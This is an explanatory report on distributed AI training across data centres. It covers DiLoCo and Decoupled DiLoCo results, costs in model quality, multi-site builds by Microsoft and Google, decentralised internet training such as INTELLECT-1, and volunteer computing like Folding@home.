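Epoch AI concluded that training one model across several data centres is technically feasible and that a shortage of power is unlikely to slow AI scaling significantly. It still expects companies to fill the largest single sites they can get first, because long links can fail, fibre that crosses state lines needs many permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links could carry. To get more than 10 gigawatts, it expects companies to combine sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

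### DiLoCo

Sites can manage with much slower links if they communicate less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method with five steps:

1. All sites start with the same parameters but use different training data.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
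4. A second optimizer treats the average difference as a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters.
5. The sites copy the shared parameters and begin the next round.

With M sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where θ_start is the shared set of parameters and θ_m is the set at site m after H steps. The second optimizer uses momentum, which means it also carries forward part of its earlier updates. Simply averaging the sites' parameters worked much less well.

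The sites exchange data once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. If the two Llama 3 sites exchanged updates every 100 steps over the 400-billion-bit-per-second link, they would lose 2.6% of their time instead of 73%. With the slowest link in the table, they would still lose about half their time.

DiLoCo changes the training process, so it can make the model better or worse. Douillard and colleagues tested it with eight workers that communicated every 500 steps, starting from a 150-million-parameter model that had already had some ordinary training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

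| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one worker | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Ordinary training, batch eight times as large | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| Ordinary training, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary training that used the same compute and time. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

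### The cost in model quality

The 2023 comparison may have unfairly favoured DiLoCo, because very large batches harm ordinary training more. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tuned both methods separately, including the batch size, for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the resulting trends to choose settings for larger models. The sites communicated every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss, a measure of prediction error, compared with ordinary training.

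| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

These differences are small, but loss falls very slowly as compute increases. The trend that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training implies that making up for a 1.1% higher loss takes about 25% more compute, and making up for a 0.3% higher loss takes about 6% more. Training the 2.4-billion-parameter model across eight sites would therefore be worthwhile only if computing there cost at least 20% less than at a single site. Training the larger model across four sites would need a discount of about 6%, and training it across two would need none.

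DiLoCo's apparent gain with two sites comes from its second optimizer, not from splitting the training. It also beat ordinary training when Charles and colleagues used it at a single site, and for the largest model it did equally well with one site and with two.

DiLoCo's lower traffic is worth little to a very large developer. In Epoch AI's design, the 6% more compute needed to offset DiLoCo's loss of quality would cost about $14 billion, while the whole fibre network would cost $410 million, or perhaps $4 billion with transceivers. Such a developer should lay the fibre and exchange gradients at every step, unless the loss of quality disappears in larger models. The trend in the table suggests that it might, but today's largest models are hundreds of times the size of the largest one tested.

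### Training through failures

Ordinary DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this wait. Each site sends one twenty-fourth of its parameters after every step and keeps training while a central program merges the pieces. The program uses whatever has arrived in time, so a site that breaks down doesn't stop the others.

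They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. A cluster split into eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single cluster that could shrink around failed chips. However, Meta's later runs had one interruption for every ten chip-years. At that rate, 1.5 million chips would fail as often as 150,000 did in the simulation, where the eight groups spent 98% of their time on useful work and the single cluster 88%. The advantage falls from 30 percentage points to 10, which is still larger than the 6% penalty estimated for four sites.

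For models of up to 9 billion parameters, quality was about the same as with ordinary training. When no chips failed, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests with eight groups and 70.1% with ordinary training. Such averages are too noisy to rule out the small differences that Charles and colleagues measured.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions using links of only 2 to 5 billion bits per second. Training was more than twenty times as fast as with ordinary methods on the same links. At two bytes per parameter, sending the full gradient once would take 38 to 96 seconds, so exchanging it at every step would leave the chips idle most of the time.

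The method can also use chips that would otherwise be idle. In one experiment, a developer had four groups of chips throughout and could borrow four more during half of the work. Borrowing them cut training time by 25% with the new method but made ordinary training 2% slower, because the extra groups meant reorganising the cluster and sending gradients over longer distances. The 25% is exactly what a perfect division of the work would give, so the figure probably leaves out some practical delays. In another test, Google mixed two generations of its TPU chips in one run without losing quality, even though the slowest group was already 18% slower than the fastest before the researchers added further variation.

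Sending fewer bits per number reduces traffic further. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over a 1,000-kilometre fibre link. A tiny model with 22,000 parameters needed only 5 bits per value instead of 16, which tripled the number of updates the link could carry. It also tolerated the link being down for 2% of the rounds. But in a test with a small language model, corrupting one in a million of the bits that set the scale for each block of values ruined the run. A developer can therefore save money by sending values at lower precision, but still has to protect the scale bits from errors.

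### What companies have built

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, according to Epoch AI. *Multicluster training* describes the general arrangement, in which each large group of TPUs holds one copy of the model and the groups exchange gradients within and between data centres. Google's largest sites suit this method because they are close together, mainly in Ohio and around the Iowa-Nebraska border, according to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia tested a longer link in May 2025, training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

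In November 2025 Microsoft announced that its new Fairwater site near Atlanta would work with another in Wisconsin as an "AI superfactory". Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the sites about 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. Microsoft built a dedicated fibre network to connect them and said it had added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the country in a year.

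The table separates the power servers can already use from what companies plan. It draws on Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and list of the largest sites. The Fairwater figures are from July 2026 and the others from November.

| Site | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 megawatts | 636 megawatts |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 megawatts | 2,263 megawatts (2028) |
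| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts | 1,925 megawatts (2028) |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | 1,531 megawatts (2027) |

The two Fairwater sites together had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and had cost about $38 billion. Linking them has so far given Microsoft about as much power as the largest single site, New Carlisle. In its announcements, Microsoft describes a network built for training across sites but doesn't report a finished model that used both. The network also lets Microsoft move separate jobs to wherever chips are free, which is useful even if no single run ever spans the two sites.

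Most developers with a gigawatt site probably don't need to split a training run across sites yet. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Fairwater Wisconsin should have 4.5 million by the second quarter of 2028. A developer might still want a second site if customers are using most of the first.

### Training over the open internet

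*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet without central control. The communities have much slower connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years at this speed if data were exchanged at every step.

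Methods like DiLoCo make smaller training runs possible across several data centres. The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. The participants trained alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, so communication took 16% of the time. The company also sent the updates as 8-bit numbers to reduce traffic.

The largest models trained this way by December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. The largest had 40 billion parameters, and another group was training one with 72 billion. Compute for such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years.

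Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, mainly because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found performed about 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second, a three-hundredth of its estimate for a leading data centre.

Training on many small machines also produces a worse model for the same amount of compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates from work by Charles and colleagues that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as one cluster to train an equally good model. Even if communication took no time, this would save money only if each unit of the participants' compute cost less than a sixth of the data centre price. An owner might accept so little for a GPU that would otherwise be idle, but a developer who has to buy the machines would do better to put them in one place.

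Reinforcement learning works better over the internet than pretraining does. In this later stage, the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Different machines can write answers separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 participants contributed to INTELLECT-2, where writing the answers used four times as much compute as updating the model.

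### Volunteer computing

Some jobs hardly need a network. SETI@home, which began in 1999, sent pieces of radio telescope recordings to volunteers, whose home computers searched them for signs of extraterrestrial life. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. Each computer works on its own piece and sends back a result, much as each machine in Google's search cluster handled its own shard.

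Suppose a piece of work takes 10 megabytes to send and a day to complete. A home connection can send it in 1.3 seconds, so communication takes about 1/65,000 of the time. Sending one gradient update for DeepSeek's model back and forth over the same connection would take eight days.

Gensyn's *GPT@home* reports that Folding@home reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s during the COVID pandemic using 2 million volunteer devices, fifteen times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of the time. Gensyn promotes decentralised AI training, but Epoch AI gives almost the same speed for Folding@home. At that speed, the devices could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, as much as GPT-4's training run. They could not have trained GPT-4 in that time, because their connections were far too slow and few would have had enough memory.

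The organiser of a volunteer project pays for servers and programmers but gets the computers and electricity free, so almost any job that divides into independent pieces is worth running this way. The total cost, including the volunteers' share, is much higher. If each Folding@home device drew an extra 100 watts, the volunteers were supplying 200 megawatts, which would cost about $146 million a year at the electricity price Epoch AI uses for data centres. Volunteers will pay that for research they care about, but a company that had to reimburse them would also have to compare their old home computers with the newest chips.
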